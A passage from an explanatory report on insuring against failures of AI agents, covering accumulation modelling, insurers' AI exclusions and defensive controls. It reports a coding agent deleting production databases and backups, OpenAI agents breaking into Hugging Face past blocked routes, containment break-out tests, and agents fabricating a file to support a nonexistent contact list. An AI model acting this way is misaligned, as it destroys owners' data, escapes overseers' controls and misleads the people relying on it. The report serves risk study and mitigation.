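With a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million, a customer that loses $600,000 receives $500,000, and one that loses $3 million receives $1 million.

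Unlike a hurricane, which affects customers who are near one another, a computer failure affects customers who share a supplier, so models of cyber accumulation need a record of who depends on whom. In *Counting the Cost* (2017), Lloyd's and the analytics firm Cyence modelled an attack in which intruders tamper with the software that runs customers' servers at a large cloud provider. In the extreme version, the average estimated economic loss was $53.1 billion, of which insurance would have covered $8.1 billion.

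The estimates for that single scenario ranged from $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion, nearly a factor of eight, even though the modellers could estimate how many companies used the cloud and how much a day's outage would cost each one.

The same method would work for an outage at a company that supplies an AI model, since agents that stop working cost their owners a certain amount an hour. It would not work for a fault that leaves the agents running but makes them act wrongly, because the loss would depend on what they did before someone stopped them.

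### Insurers' response to AI

By late November 2025, three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to claims about chatbots and AI agents, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). The Financial Times first reported the insurers' warning of billions of dollars in claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

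Not every request meant that an insurer was withdrawing cover. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Berkley's proposed wording, which would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option for later.

Most of the incidents that AI Central lists as reasons for the retreat did not involve agents. A solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false statement in an AI-written search summary. A tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after staff approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. These cases show that AI can lead to large claims, but they are weak evidence about what a fleet of agents might do.

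Insurers fear many claims from one error more than a single large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), it could not absorb 10,000 claims that all follow from one AI provider's error.

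Whether claims share a cause matters more than how many there are, since 10,000 claims of $50,000 also total $500 million. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies with a limit of $500,000, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about 100 of them a year, or $50 million, and can cover that by charging each customer $7,000. If all the claims depend on one shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer owes $5 billion, which is 71 years of premiums. Selling more policies does not help, because every new customer adds to the same loss. Nagaraj and Lee therefore advise regulators to limit how many firms depend on one model before anything goes wrong.

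In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which companies buy against claims by outsiders for injury, damage to property or defamation. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one removes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
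- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

AI Central describes the wording as regulator-approved. Insurers can choose whether to use it, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover several AI risks. But insurers rely heavily on ISO forms, so Jones Day tells customers to expect wide adoption.

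Cyber insurers have moved in the other direction. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, although often for small amounts. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude any event in which one AI failure hits many customers at once, the scenario Kalinich described.

Insurers also tend to write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder causes the loss. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The agent used a valid login with too many permissions, so there was no break-in for a policy to cover.

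Some insurers have begun to sell cover written for such cases. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, on sale from 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy applies when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. It can pay for misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. It would presumably have covered PocketOS's loss, which happened without an attacker.

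An insurer may want an exclusion even if it expects few AI claims. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, and an AI loss might have fallen under any of several policies. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage. Such coverage makes accumulation hard to calculate, because the insurer has to include every policy that a court might later apply to AI.

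Insurers have already had this problem with malware. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the NotPetya malware damaged its computers in 2017. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the insurers could not use the policies' war exclusion to refuse payment. An insurer can enter zero losses in a scenario for policies that clearly exclude AI.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on OECD.AI, argues that insurers should reward careful companies instead of excluding AI. An insurer could, for example, require spending caps and separate backups as a condition of cover. That would reduce many losses, but the insurer would still have to decide how much it could afford to pay if a model shared by its customers failed for all of them at once.

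### The Australian report's tests and controls

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They sort deployments by who can set the rules: one organisation that runs every agent, several organisations with an agreement, or nobody, as on the open internet. For each failure they offer controls and let the deploying organisation choose which to adopt.

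Their stress and chaos testing fits the definition of a stress test above. Testers remove one agent from a group, corrupt another's output, delay replies or return contradictory results, and measure whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. In containment tests, people take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of its restrictions. This is closer to a reverse stress test, because the testers know the outcome they want and look for a way to reach it.

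Agents from different companies need joint tests because no company can inspect another's agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies with a shared agreement commit to testing their agents together in one environment. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are expensive, need many repeated runs and may differ widely from real use.

The recommended controls include limits on how many sub-agents run at once, how fast they send requests and how much of the available resources they use. Circuit breakers stop an agent that exceeds a set limit, and exposure limits cap how much a company's agents may risk in dealings with unknown agents. Reid and colleagues concede that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

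None of these tests or controls comes with a figure for a whole population of agents, but an operator could calculate one for some quantities. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 agents and lets each start at most five sub-agents, which cannot start any of their own, so the population cannot exceed 60,000. If each agent and sub-agent can make at most 60 requests a minute, the platform will handle at most 3.6 million requests a minute, though this does not limit the harm those requests do.

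Nobody can impose such a ceiling on the open internet, where even the number of agents is uncertain. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million registered agents. The researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind them.

### Events that nobody put on the list

A list of scenarios can include only what the people who wrote it thought of. OpenAI's engineers had blocked every route they knew of, but their agents found a new one and broke into Hugging Face.

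Reid and colleagues describe a milder failure that few planners would have listed. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and files, four agents were organising an event in 2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as evidence that the list existed. The four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

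Knowing about past incidents would help planners write better lists, but few companies disclose their own. Reid and colleagues say that public databases mostly record the dramatic failures, while companies keep quiet about the subtler ones they find internally. A reverse stress test depends less on the planners' imagination because they only have to think of the losses, not the causes, though they can still overlook a loss.

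Insurers can cap their losses without imagining every scenario, because a policy limit works like a charger's rated power. If an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay at most $500,000 a year for AI claims, it will pay at most $5 billion a year, whatever the agents do. For this bound to hold, each limit must apply to the total of a customer's claims and legal costs for the year, and no other policy can pay for the same loss.

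The bound limits only what the insurer pays. If a shared fault cost each of the 10,000 customers $3 million, the total loss would be $30 billion, and the customers and the people they harmed would bear $25 billion of it. In the cloud scenario, $45 billion of the $53.1 billion loss was uninsured. An AI exclusion reduces the insurer's maximum payment to zero without changing what the agents can do, though a company that must bear the whole loss has more reason to limit its agents.
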